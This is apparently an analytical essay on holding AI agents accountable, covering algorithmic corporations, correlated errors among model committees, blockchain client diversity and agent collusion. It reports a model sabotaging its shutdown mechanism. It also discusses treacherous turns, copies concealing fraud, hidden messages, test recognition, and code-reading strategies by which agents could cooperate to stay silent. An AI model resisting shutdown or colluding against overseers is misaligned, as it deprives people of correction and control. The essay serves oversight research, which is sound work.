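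Comparing AI companies to employers overlooks that a company can retrain its model, whereas an employer cannot redesign its staff. If the company had to pay for every harm its agents caused, however careful it had been, it would have a reason to improve them or keep the worst ones off the market. This would not help when the company is bankrupt or beyond the courts' reach, and small operators can modify models that anyone may download. So the case for penalising agents is strongest where no solvent person or company can be made to pay for the harm.

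To penalise an agent effectively, a court has to know how far its goals extend. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna gets the blame whenever either behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does, so the court has to find the twin who misbehaved. If instead each twin is satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one deters neither, and Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes to keep Betty free, so the court has to punish both.

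The 100 instances in the fraud example are like twins who share their successes, so for deterrence they count as one agent. By the same reasoning, several models from different companies could count as one agent, and copies of a single model could count as several. If a user tells one copy to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen, the copies might treat each other as partners or as competitors. Counting agents by their goals therefore gives different results from counting instances, weights or principals. It is also harder, because nobody can yet reliably read an AI system's goals from its weights, and behaviour is an imperfect guide, since two instances can act alike for different reasons.

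Experiments by Palisade Research, cited by Arbel and colleagues, offer some evidence about whether models take their copies into account. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would never run again, sabotage became more common among the models that had already resisted. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their concern to copies. But the added sentence was also more alarming, and the models may have responded to its tone or to stories about machines facing deletion. A better test would keep the wording equally alarming and change only whether other copies existed.

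### A company that agents run

Courts have governed corporations for centuries, largely through their property, even though corporations have, as an old complaint puts it, "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Arbel and colleagues want to govern AI agents the same way, through an *algorithmic corporation*, or *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold assets, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its human owners would have to disclose who they were, and this would supply thin identity. As with an ordinary company, someone who won a lawsuit against an A-corp could take everything it had, but normally not the owners' other wealth. Courts could reach that wealth too if the owners had used the A-corp to hide a fraud or had left it with too little money.

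The A-corp would act through a digital certificate. When the company starts, one agent receives a master key, a secret code for signing messages so that others can check the signature but not forge it. This agent can issue limited passes to other agents, such as one to inspect network settings or one to spend up to $100. A bank that receives an instruction checks the signature against a public registry and the amount against the pass. The bank does not need to know which instance sent the instruction or whether that instance existed before. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the passes back to the master key. The A-corp cannot blame a subordinate for exceeding its orders, because the law does not recognize the subordinate and treats its acts as the company's.

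Arbel and colleagues expect these rules to make each A-corp behave as a single agent with consistent goals, without anyone having to inspect those goals. They reason that agents need money and computing power for almost any purpose. If the keyholder shares full control with an agent that has different aims, that agent can spend the company's assets on those aims or commit an offence that the company has to pay for. A competent keyholder will therefore give wide powers only to agents it is confident share its goals, give others narrow powers, and audit every agent.

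Under this arrangement, an agent can trust an exact copy of itself with the master key if its goal is for users to get help, whoever provides it. If its goal is to be the one that helps them, it should keep the key, because the copy would want to use the assets for its own attempts.

Keyholders will sometimes misjudge other agents, and selection is supposed to correct their mistakes. If two agents with conflicting goals both had full control, each would rush to spend the assets before the other did, until the A-corp could no longer pay for the computing power to run them. Over time, the surviving A-corps would tend to have consistent aims. Arbel and colleagues call A-corps "markets for personal identity".

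Selection of this kind rewards consistency, but an A-corp can pursue a harmful goal consistently. Selection is also slow, and a badly run A-corp could do serious damage before going bankrupt. Evidence from human firms supports the prediction only modestly, since large firms can survive for decades with departments that work against each other.

The agents may also have little reason to care about the assets. Human owners can withdraw them as dividends or close the company, leaving an agent that behaved well with nothing. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of a profitable A-corp might let its agents spend part of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such a salary, confiscating the assets punishes the owner and affects the agent only if the agent still needs them for its task.

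The keyholder of an A-corp can audit its subordinates and revoke their passes, and outsiders can sue the company, but a subordinate that discovers misconduct by the keyholder has no legal standing to challenge it. The proposal therefore makes a group of agents answerable to the people around it but gives the group's members no democratic check on whoever runs it.

Setting up A-corps would take new law. Delaware, where many large US companies register, requires company directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee come closer to allowing A-corps because both recognise decentralised autonomous organisations as legal entities, which lets software do some of the work of human managers. But such organisations are often meant to be anonymous, whereas A-corps would need named owners and the public registry, which did not exist when Arbel and colleagues wrote. They doubt that voluntary registration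 would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, and a money launderer would prefer an unregistered partner. They propose eventually requiring agents that act in public to work through A-corps, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials.

### What happens when the penalty falls on a pool

An A-corp changes the calculation for the fraud described earlier. Suppose that the 100 instances work through one A-corp, whose assets are worth 100 to their shared goal. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a court will discover the fraud and take everything, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, twice what the fraud gains. An agent that weighs costs against benefits will leave it alone, even though the certain deletion of one instance did not deter it. In general, a penalty deters when

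*p* × *L* > *g*,

where *p* is the probability that the penalty falls, *L* is the loss it inflicts on the agent's goal, and *g* is the gain from the offence.

The result depends on the agent keeping its assets in one A-corp. If it divides them among ten A-corps with 10 each, a 10 per cent chance of losing one is an expected loss of only 1, and the fraud is profitable again. Arbel and colleagues think that registration costs, capital requirements and inconvenience would discourage this, and they want courts to be quick to hold owners personally liable for it. Courts have not always done so with human firms. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which they cite, a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian whom one of the cabs had injured.

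Confiscating the whole pool also stops the work of 99 instances that did nothing wrong. This may not be unfair to them if they have no interests of their own, but it harms customers who relied on them. The court doesn't have to find out which instance committed the fraud or why, so a forged instruction or a fault in training could go uncorrected and cause another fraud. If an agent would lose everything even for a small fraud, the threat gives it little reason not to commit a larger one.

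Pooling also discourages instances from reporting one another. Once the fraud has happened, staying silent costs an expected 10, whereas a report that leads to confiscation costs 100. A court could correct this by offering a lower fine to A-corps that report themselves. A fine of 8, for example, would make both the fraud and the cover-up unprofitable, because it is more than the 5 that the fraud brought in but less than the expected cost of silence.

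An instance that cares only about its own task may ignore the pool. If it will shut down tomorrow, a judgment next year makes no difference to it, though the prospect of immediate deletion might. A court often can't tell whether an agent cares about the pool, so it would probably have to threaten both the pool and the instance.

### Fear, betrayal and wealth

Some readers will object that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, and that expecting the same of software is anthropomorphism. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents need only act in ways that tend to achieve goals and adjust when an option becomes less favourable. They note that even bacteria change course to avoid toxins. This answers the objection well, but leaves open whether agents respond to legal penalties in practice. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their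 behaviour as the legal payoffs change, but a model that reacts to payoffs it has just read about may still overlook a lawsuit that nobody has mentioned. The analogy with ordinary companies doesn't settle the question either, because company fines ultimately affect managers and shareholders, who are people and can lose jobs and savings.

Another worry is the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. A-corps might help such a system gather the resources it needs. Arbel and colleagues answer that it would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and seize what an A-corp owns. They add that an agent with a lawful way to acquire assets has less to gain from revolt, and that other A-corps would defend a legal order they profit from.

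These replies are convincing for agents that remain weaker than the authorities. But if a system expects to escape the courts altogether through a revolt worth 5,000 to its goal, even the certain loss of assets worth 100 will not deter it. Help from other A-corps also depends on their having different goals. If many of them run on the same model, they may share the flaw that makes one turn against people.

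Arbel and colleagues also consider whether successful A-corps would grow into an AI oligarchy, or contribute to *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over economic and political work. They argue that without A-corps, the profits from automation will probably go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Voters could ban A-corps from critical sectors, limit their size based on their record, or require developers to train models in different ways so that the models' goals are less alike.

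Those measures would answer much of the objection if governments adopted them, but the reply assumes that human voters will keep enough power to make that happen. The more of the economy A-corps ran, the more a government would depend on their taxes, and the more money their owners could spend lobbying against limits. It would be safer to set limits on size and rules for diversity before A-corps became rich.

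## Does a majority of copies know more than one copy?

Courts can only penalise misconduct that somebody has noticed. A common way to notice more of it is to ask several judges and follow the majority, as the company with nine copies of one model on its payments committee does. The *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, gives conditions under which this works. Suppose that an odd number *n* of people vote between two options, one of which is correct, and that each independently has the same probability *p* of choosing it. The majority is then right with probability

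*P*ₙ = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

If *p* is above one half, this probability rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time, a majority of nine 90 per cent, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9 per cent. If *p* is below one half, the probability falls with every pair added and approaches zero. When each of 101 voters is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

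The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that such theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect. For example, an invoice is either forged or genuine, so a majority can be right or wrong about it. But the best way for 100 agents to divide computing time may depend on what they want, and then there may be no correct answer for the majority to find.

Voters are independent if, once we know the right answer, learning that one of them got it wrong doesn't help us predict whether another did. They then tend to err on different questions, so the others can outvote whoever is wrong. Humans don't fully meet this condition either, since they read the same newspapers and find the same questions hard. The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) called the condition "notoriously violated" and proved a replacement theorem, in which large crowds are fallible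 but still do better than small groups. For copies of one model, the useful question is how much better a large group does than a small one.

### What a shared mistake costs

Suppose that with probability *q*, all the copies judge a case the same way for the same reason, so that a single draw decides every vote. Otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability

*qp* + (1 − *q*)*P*ₙ ≤ *qp* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − *q*(1 − *p*).

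With *q* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.7, the limit is 91 per cent, however many copies there are. Nine copies reach 84 per cent, and 101 copies get very close to 91.

Statisticians often summarise the loss as an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The share of correct votes among *n* independent voters has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, so the vote share is only as steady as that of

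*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. A thousand votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3.3, and however many more people or copies vote, the total never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

The effective number of votes measures how steady the vote share is and does not determine accuracy. In the example above, *ρ* = *q* = 0.3, so a large committee has about 3.3 effective votes, yet it is right 91 per cent of the time, while three independent voters would be right 78 per cent of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a different model, in which each voter's judgement is the sum of a shared influence and a private one. As the committee grows, the majority's error falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*)/√*ρ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *ρ* is the correlation between the underlying judgements. For *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.3, this gives an accuracy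 of about 83 per cent.

The two results differ because accuracy depends on how often the shared influence makes most voters wrong together. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for voters who are independent apart from some common circumstance. As the committee grows, its error rate approaches the proportion of circumstances in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose half of a company's invoices are easy, so each copy judges them correctly 90 per cent of the time, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 60 per cent. Because their errors are correlated, the copies never count as more than about eight independent votes, but a large enough committee will still get almost every invoice right. If accuracy on the hard invoices is 40 per cent instead, a large committee gets almost all the hard ones wrong, so it is right only about half the time overall, while one copy is right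 65 per cent of the time.

In less extreme cases, the committee has a best size. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses nine workers who usually err at one rate but occasionally share a failure and err at another. Suppose each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time in ordinary cases and 70 per cent of the time in the one case in ten that contains a trap. A single copy is then wrong in 16 per cent of all cases. A majority vote is wrong in 9.0 per cent with seven copies, 9.1 per cent with nine, and 10 per cent with a very large number, because a very large committee gets almost every trap case wrong.

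In these calculations, hard cases arise by chance, but a fraudster chooses which invoice to submit. If the committee's model is available to the public, the fraudster can run a private copy, try forgeries on it until one passes, and send that one to the company. Nobody can test forgeries this way on nine human officials. A committee's accuracy on randomly chosen cases is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against someone trying to deceive it.

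### Programs written apart

Engineers once hoped to make software safe by the same method. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write their own version of a program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and adopts the majority's output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and fail independently, they should both fail only once in a million runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson thought programmers might find the same parts of a problem difficult and make the same mistakes.

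*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared 27 versions of one program. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of them and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote the other 18, with instructions not to discuss the work with one another. The program examined simulated radar signals and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

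Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one version. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the computers rounded their results. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student handled only one of the two possible angles. Separating the students didn't prevent shared faults, since those in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities.

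Voting could still have been useful. At most eight of the 27 versions failed on any test, so a majority of all 27 would have been right on all one million tests. Voting was riskier with the few versions that engineers could afford, since two wrong versions out of three can outvote the correct one. Knight and Leveson concluded only that reliability may be lower than a theory of independent failure predicts, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

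Butler and Finelli at NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could show that versions of a program fail independently if the software must almost never fail, because an engineer would have to wait too long to see enough joint failures. A company that tests its nine copies on a few thousand old invoices has the same problem, because the sample may not include the rare forgery that deceives all of them.

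Language models have made new versions of a program easy to produce, and people have started to experiment with N-version programming again, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The students had at least been educated separately, whereas versions written by one model all come from the same training.

### Thirty copies of one model

Copies with the same instructions vote differently only because of randomness in how they choose words. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how much this randomness contributes, using 174,384 votes from a range of models. Each model answered every item once with the randomness turned off and three times with it turned up. The judgements underlying a model's repeated answers had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three answers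 reduced the average loss from errors by only 0.001.

Very different tasks give similar results. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested how well models predict individual people's votes. Anthropic's Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of the voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84 to 90 per cent. Using five runs instead of one made no measurable difference for the group whose votes the models predicted worst. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two answers from the same model. At that correlation, thirty answers are worth about as much as 1.1 independent answers.

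Human committees often decide better when they talk before voting. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether copies of a model do too. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who described how each person contributes less in a larger team. They ran up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two difficult multiple-choice tests and a set of mathematical word problems. Each copy answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing what all the others had written.

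The variety of answers was measured as 2 to the power of *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the answers in bits. This measure is 2 if the copies split evenly between two answers, and about 1.2 if 29 of 30 agree. After debate, it levelled off at about 1.2 on the multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on the word problems as more copies took part. Without debate, thirty copies produced the equivalent of about six different answers to the word problems, but this variety was less valuable than it appears because many of the answers were different wrong numbers.

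Most of the improvement from debate apparently came from taking a second look. Accuracy on the word problems rose from 10 per cent to about 26 per cent with debate, but it reached about 28 per cent when copies saw only their own previous answer and revised it. Seeing answers to unrelated questions also had much the same effect on the variety of copies' answers as seeing their own. This supports Rousseau's worry about voters who confer before deciding, though only for small models on questions with short answers.

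Bertalanič and Fortuna also varied how many other copies each copy consulted. Agreement depended mainly on the number of copies consulted multiplied by the number of rounds, so consulting four copies once had roughly the same effect as consulting one copy four times. An organisation that lets each agent talk to only a few others may therefore delay conformity without preventing it.

Mixing three small models from different developers raised the ceiling on varied answers from about 1.2 to 1.9 on one multiple-choice test, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. Under debate, no change to how copies communicated raised the ceiling that much. More capable models had lower ceilings. On one of the multiple-choice tests, copies of a larger Qwen model agreed with each other almost completely, as did copies of a model that reasons at length before answering.

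### Different names, similar mistakes

If a company replaces its nine copies with nine different models, it gets more independence, but much less than nine fully independent models would provide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another set of 12,032. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average in the smaller group, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. In the larger group, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

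After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller group and 7 in the larger one. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed.

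Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a committee of nine models, the size used here, from seven developers. The models read pairs of short passages and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. On 1,000 items from the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones.

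The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of those items. In a simulation where each model kept its individual weaknesses but erred independently, the majority was right on about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Rewording the question barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it.

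Kohli estimated that ten randomly chosen people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kind of task. This comparison favours people, because they also supplied the answer key. If almost everyone misread a passage in the same way, the study marked them right and marked any model wrong if it had read the passage properly.

A majority vote of the nine models also did no better than the best single model on the main dataset, where that model scored 71.8 per cent, and did worse on two other datasets. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the legal questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 87 per cent of cases on average.

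These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires knowing the right answers. The models on Kohli's committee were right 67.5 per cent of the time on average, so the majority was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a model picked at random would be. That gain is useful, but much smaller than independent voters would provide.

Three studies that measured correlations between models' errors found little sign that models from one developer resemble each other much more than models from different developers. One of them, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), had six leading models choose the better answer in each of a set of pairs, and calculated that the six models together were worth 1.88 independent votes.

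| Study | Two answers from one model | Models from one developer | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 | No clear difference from other pairs | 0.59 (all pairs of different models) |
| Kohli | Not measured | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Not measured | 0.40 (Google's Gemini models) | 0.42 |

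In Kohli's study, the two models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the effective number of votes to 1.9.

Some pairs of models are only weakly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between a leading model and one with freely downloadable weights was only 0.07. But the leading models were more accurate on that test, so adding weaker models to a committee for the sake of independence would sacrifice some competence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, far below Kohli's figure for the same two brands, while several other models were correlated at about 0.90. The two studies used different tasks and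 measures. A company that wants independent judges should therefore measure their errors on its own work, since results from other tests may not carry over.

The correlation may also grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if they are unrelated, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel and colleagues corrected for this with

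*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

where *c*_obs is the agreement observed, weighted by how confident the models were in each option, and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

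Those models are old, but newer work is consistent with the finding. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports about three times as much excess agreement between two models from 2026 as between two from 2024. Its newer models included more of the leading commercial ones, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of capability.

Similarity affects auditing as well as voting. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model. The researchers did not show that similarity caused the higher marks, but it plausibly could, because a judge would mark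 as correct a mistake it would make itself.

Appeals have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, an applicant to 20 firms would have had about a 0.3 per cent chance (0.75²⁰) of being rejected by all of them. In the simulation, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, but an applicant whom one model misjudged would have gained little by applying to another firm.

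### When voting still helps

Voting works well against random errors. Suppose a copy adds up a long column of figures correctly only 30 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are spread over dozens of totals. The correct total will usually get more votes than any other, even though most copies are wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna found this pattern in the word problems. Voting fails when most of the mistakes are the same wrong answer, as in the Colombian legal test.

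Copies can also make different mistakes if they see different evidence. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to build three classifiers that sorted speakers at city council meetings into members of the public and others. Each classifier was given a different selection of the recording or of worked examples. The majority was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three alone. For the payments committee, this suggests giving one copy the supplier's history, another the bank records and a third the delivery notes, instead of giving all nine the same invoice.

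Changing the form of the task helps less. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programs into exact logical statements. On one test, two wrong statements had the same meaning about 25 per cent of the time when they were in the same formal language, and 22 per cent when they were in different ones. On another test, the figures were 10 and 6 per cent.

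Requiring unanimous agreement can be better than taking a majority when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If two independent auditors each wrongly clear 10 per cent of forged invoices, and a payment needs approval from both, only 1 per cent of forgeries get through. More genuine payments will be held up, which may be acceptable. The benefit is smaller if the auditors are copies, because the second tends to clear the same forgeries as the first.

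When some models have many more representatives than others, another option is to limit how much each group counts. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, proposes that each family of related models settle on one answer and cast one vote. If the errors within a family are almost perfectly correlated, ten members provide about as much information as one but get ten votes in an ordinary count. The rule resembles giving one vote to each set of weights. It prevents the largest family from dominating, but it has no advantage when families are the same size, and it can't remove mistakes that different families share.

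### When seventy computers share a bug

Computers that keep copies of the same record also have to reach decisions together, and some of them may be broken or under an attacker's control. Engineers call a fault *Byzantine* if the computer can behave in any way at all, including sending different messages to different partners. A network of *n* computers, or *nodes*, can reach agreement despite *f* such faults if

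*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

A network of 100 nodes can tolerate 33 faulty ones. Because those 33 might never vote, the network adopts a record once 67 nodes have voted for it. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 nodes, and since at most 33 of those are faulty, at least one is honest. An honest node won't vote for two conflicting records, so the network can't adopt both. With 34 faulty nodes, every node the two groups share could be faulty, and the network could adopt both records.

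The formula limits how many nodes may be faulty, whatever the cause. But engineers who rely on it usually expect nodes to fail independently, or expect an attacker to have to break into them one at a time. If 70 of the 100 nodes run the same buggy program, a single input can make all 70 faulty at once. They can then adopt a false record without the other 30, even though every message is correctly signed and every vote is properly counted.

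Ethereum, a large blockchain, has had to deal with this risk. It records transactions in blocks, and participants called *validators*, who put up a deposit, vote on each block. A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the votes support it. Validators can choose among several programs, called *clients*, that different teams have written to follow the same rules.

The Ethereum Foundation's *Finalized no. 33* (2022) describes how the damage a bug in one client can do depends on the share of validators running that software. If the share is more than a third, the bug can stop blocks from becoming final. Above half, it can determine which version of the chain the network builds on, and above two-thirds it can make an invalid block final. At the time, more than two-thirds of validators still ran a client called Prysm, and client shares had not changed in six months despite the foundation's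 appeals.

Ethereum's use of several clients has limited the damage from bugs in practice. Unchained, a news site, reported a bug in Nethermind, a client used by about 8 per cent of validators, too few to threaten the network. More than four-fifths were using its main competitor, Geth, and the incident started a discussion of what a similar bug in Geth would do. In 2016, attackers exploited a weakness in Geth by making it carry out a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients did not have the flaw, so the network kept running while developers repaired Geth, according to *Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website.

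The most serious kind of failure has occurred on Holesky, an Ethereum test network. A bug in the software that most validators were running made them vote for an invalid chain. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* reports that one other client kept producing valid blocks but could not make them final because too many votes were on the wrong chain. The validators with the bug were honest, and the failure required no attacker. *Finalize invalid block*, a note by Ethereum developers, says that the main network has never finalised an invalid block.

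Ethereum also gives validators a financial reason to avoid the most popular client. It takes away part of a validator's deposit for certain violations, and eth2book.info's *Part 2* explains that the penalty is much heavier when many validators commit them together. Someone who uses a rare client therefore risks less if it goes wrong. A similar rule could make companies pay more when their agents fail because of a widely used model, though Prysm's continued popularity suggests that such a penalty may not change behaviour quickly.

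When two Ethereum clients disagree about a block, developers can consult the written rules to establish which one is wrong, even if the faulty client has 90 per cent of the votes. No such rules exist for a committee of language models deciding whether an unusual invoice is honest. If eight models approve the invoice and one objects, the company can't tell from the count whether the objector is wrong or the other eight share a mistake, so someone has to look at the invoice.

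## Is it hard for machine agents to conspire?

A person who looks at the invoice can catch an honest mistake made by eight copies. But the copies might instead knowingly approve a forged invoice and hide the evidence. *Collusion* is cooperation among agents against the interests of the people they should serve or check, and a conspiracy is secret collusion.

Large human conspiracies tend to fail because people have trouble finding accomplices, trusting them and keeping them quiet. A clerk who wants to steal from an employer has to sound out a colleague, who may go to the police. A willing colleague may later keep more than the agreed share. Both then have to stay silent for years, even if they quarrel or a prosecutor offers one of them a lighter sentence. Each extra member adds another chance of failure, which is partly why Madison, in *The Federalist 10*, expected an unjust majority in a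 large republic to have trouble acting together.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose that 700 agents know about a plot, roughly the number of OpenAI agents that joined an attack on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them reports is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999,

so the plot stays secret less than once in 1,000 attempts. If all 700 share one disposition, so that a single draw decides for everybody, the probability is only 1 per cent. The plotters could then recruit another thousand members at no extra risk.

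Real copies fall between these extremes, because they share weights but differ in their instructions and memories. A copy that has just read the company's fraud policy may be more likely to report than one that has spent a week chasing late payments. Suppose that nine models in ten come out of training with no inclination to report their copies in any context. In the tenth, each copy has a 10 per cent chance of reporting, depending on what it has read. A copy of a randomly chosen model still reports 1 per cent of the time, but the probability that 700 copies of that model expose the plot is

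0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁷⁰⁰) ≈ 0.1.

That is about the same as for a plot of ten independent people. Once the group is large, doubling the number of copies would barely change it. The result depends on whether training left the model with any inclination to report, and whether some copy's context could trigger it.

In the voting experiments, copies with the same instructions gave nearly the same judgements every time, which suggests that they are close to the 1 per cent end. Copies with different roles, evidence and principals are probably further from it. However, the copies in these experiments were judging invoices, and they may behave differently when deciding whether to inform on a partner.

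A shared disposition can also help the overseers. If a developer trains a model whose copies each report plots 99 per cent of the time, the first copy a plotter approaches will almost certainly report the plot, and the plotter has no more sympathetic copy to try. The developer can stage thousands of fake plots to measure how often copies report, which no employer could do with a human clerk. These tests may mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Overseers can also read the messages that agents store on a server, though researchers are studying whether models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

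### When an agent can read its partner's code

Police often break conspiracies by offering each suspect a reward for informing on the other. Game theorists call the suspects' situation a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two agents have concealed a fraud, and each must decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to stay silent or report it. The table gives the value of each outcome to the agent making the choice.

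| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays silent | 3 | 0 |
| Agent reports | 5 | 1 |

Each agent gets more by reporting, whatever its partner does. Both therefore report, which is good for the company they defrauded, but each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had stayed silent.

The company loses this advantage if the agents are programs that can read each other's text. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who submit programs to act for them. In the fraud example, each could submit this one:

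*If the other program's text is identical to mine, stay silent. Otherwise, report.*

If both players submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program reports and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. The players don't have to trust each other or expect to meet again, because the programs check whether their texts match.

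Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players. Each program lists an agreed action for every player and a punishment for anyone whose program differs. These programs can make an agreement stable if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure while all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the fraud example, an agent can always secure 1 by reporting, so the agents could even agree that one always stays silent while the other reports half the time. The first would get 1.5 on average and the second 4, and neither could do better by submitting another program.

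Reading each other's code makes collusion possible but not certain. If both players submit programs that always report, neither can gain by switching, so mutual reporting is also an equilibrium.

Exact matching is also fragile, since one extra space in a program's text ends the cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the matching program CliqueBot. They expected a population of such programs to resemble a war between incompatible cliques. An overseer could exploit this fragility by giving every agent a slightly different program.

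### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues used a proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In the fraud example, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means reporting.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they cooperate anyway. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. The argument then runs as follows:

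1. Let *S* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If *S* is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so *S* will be true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 from FairBot's code.
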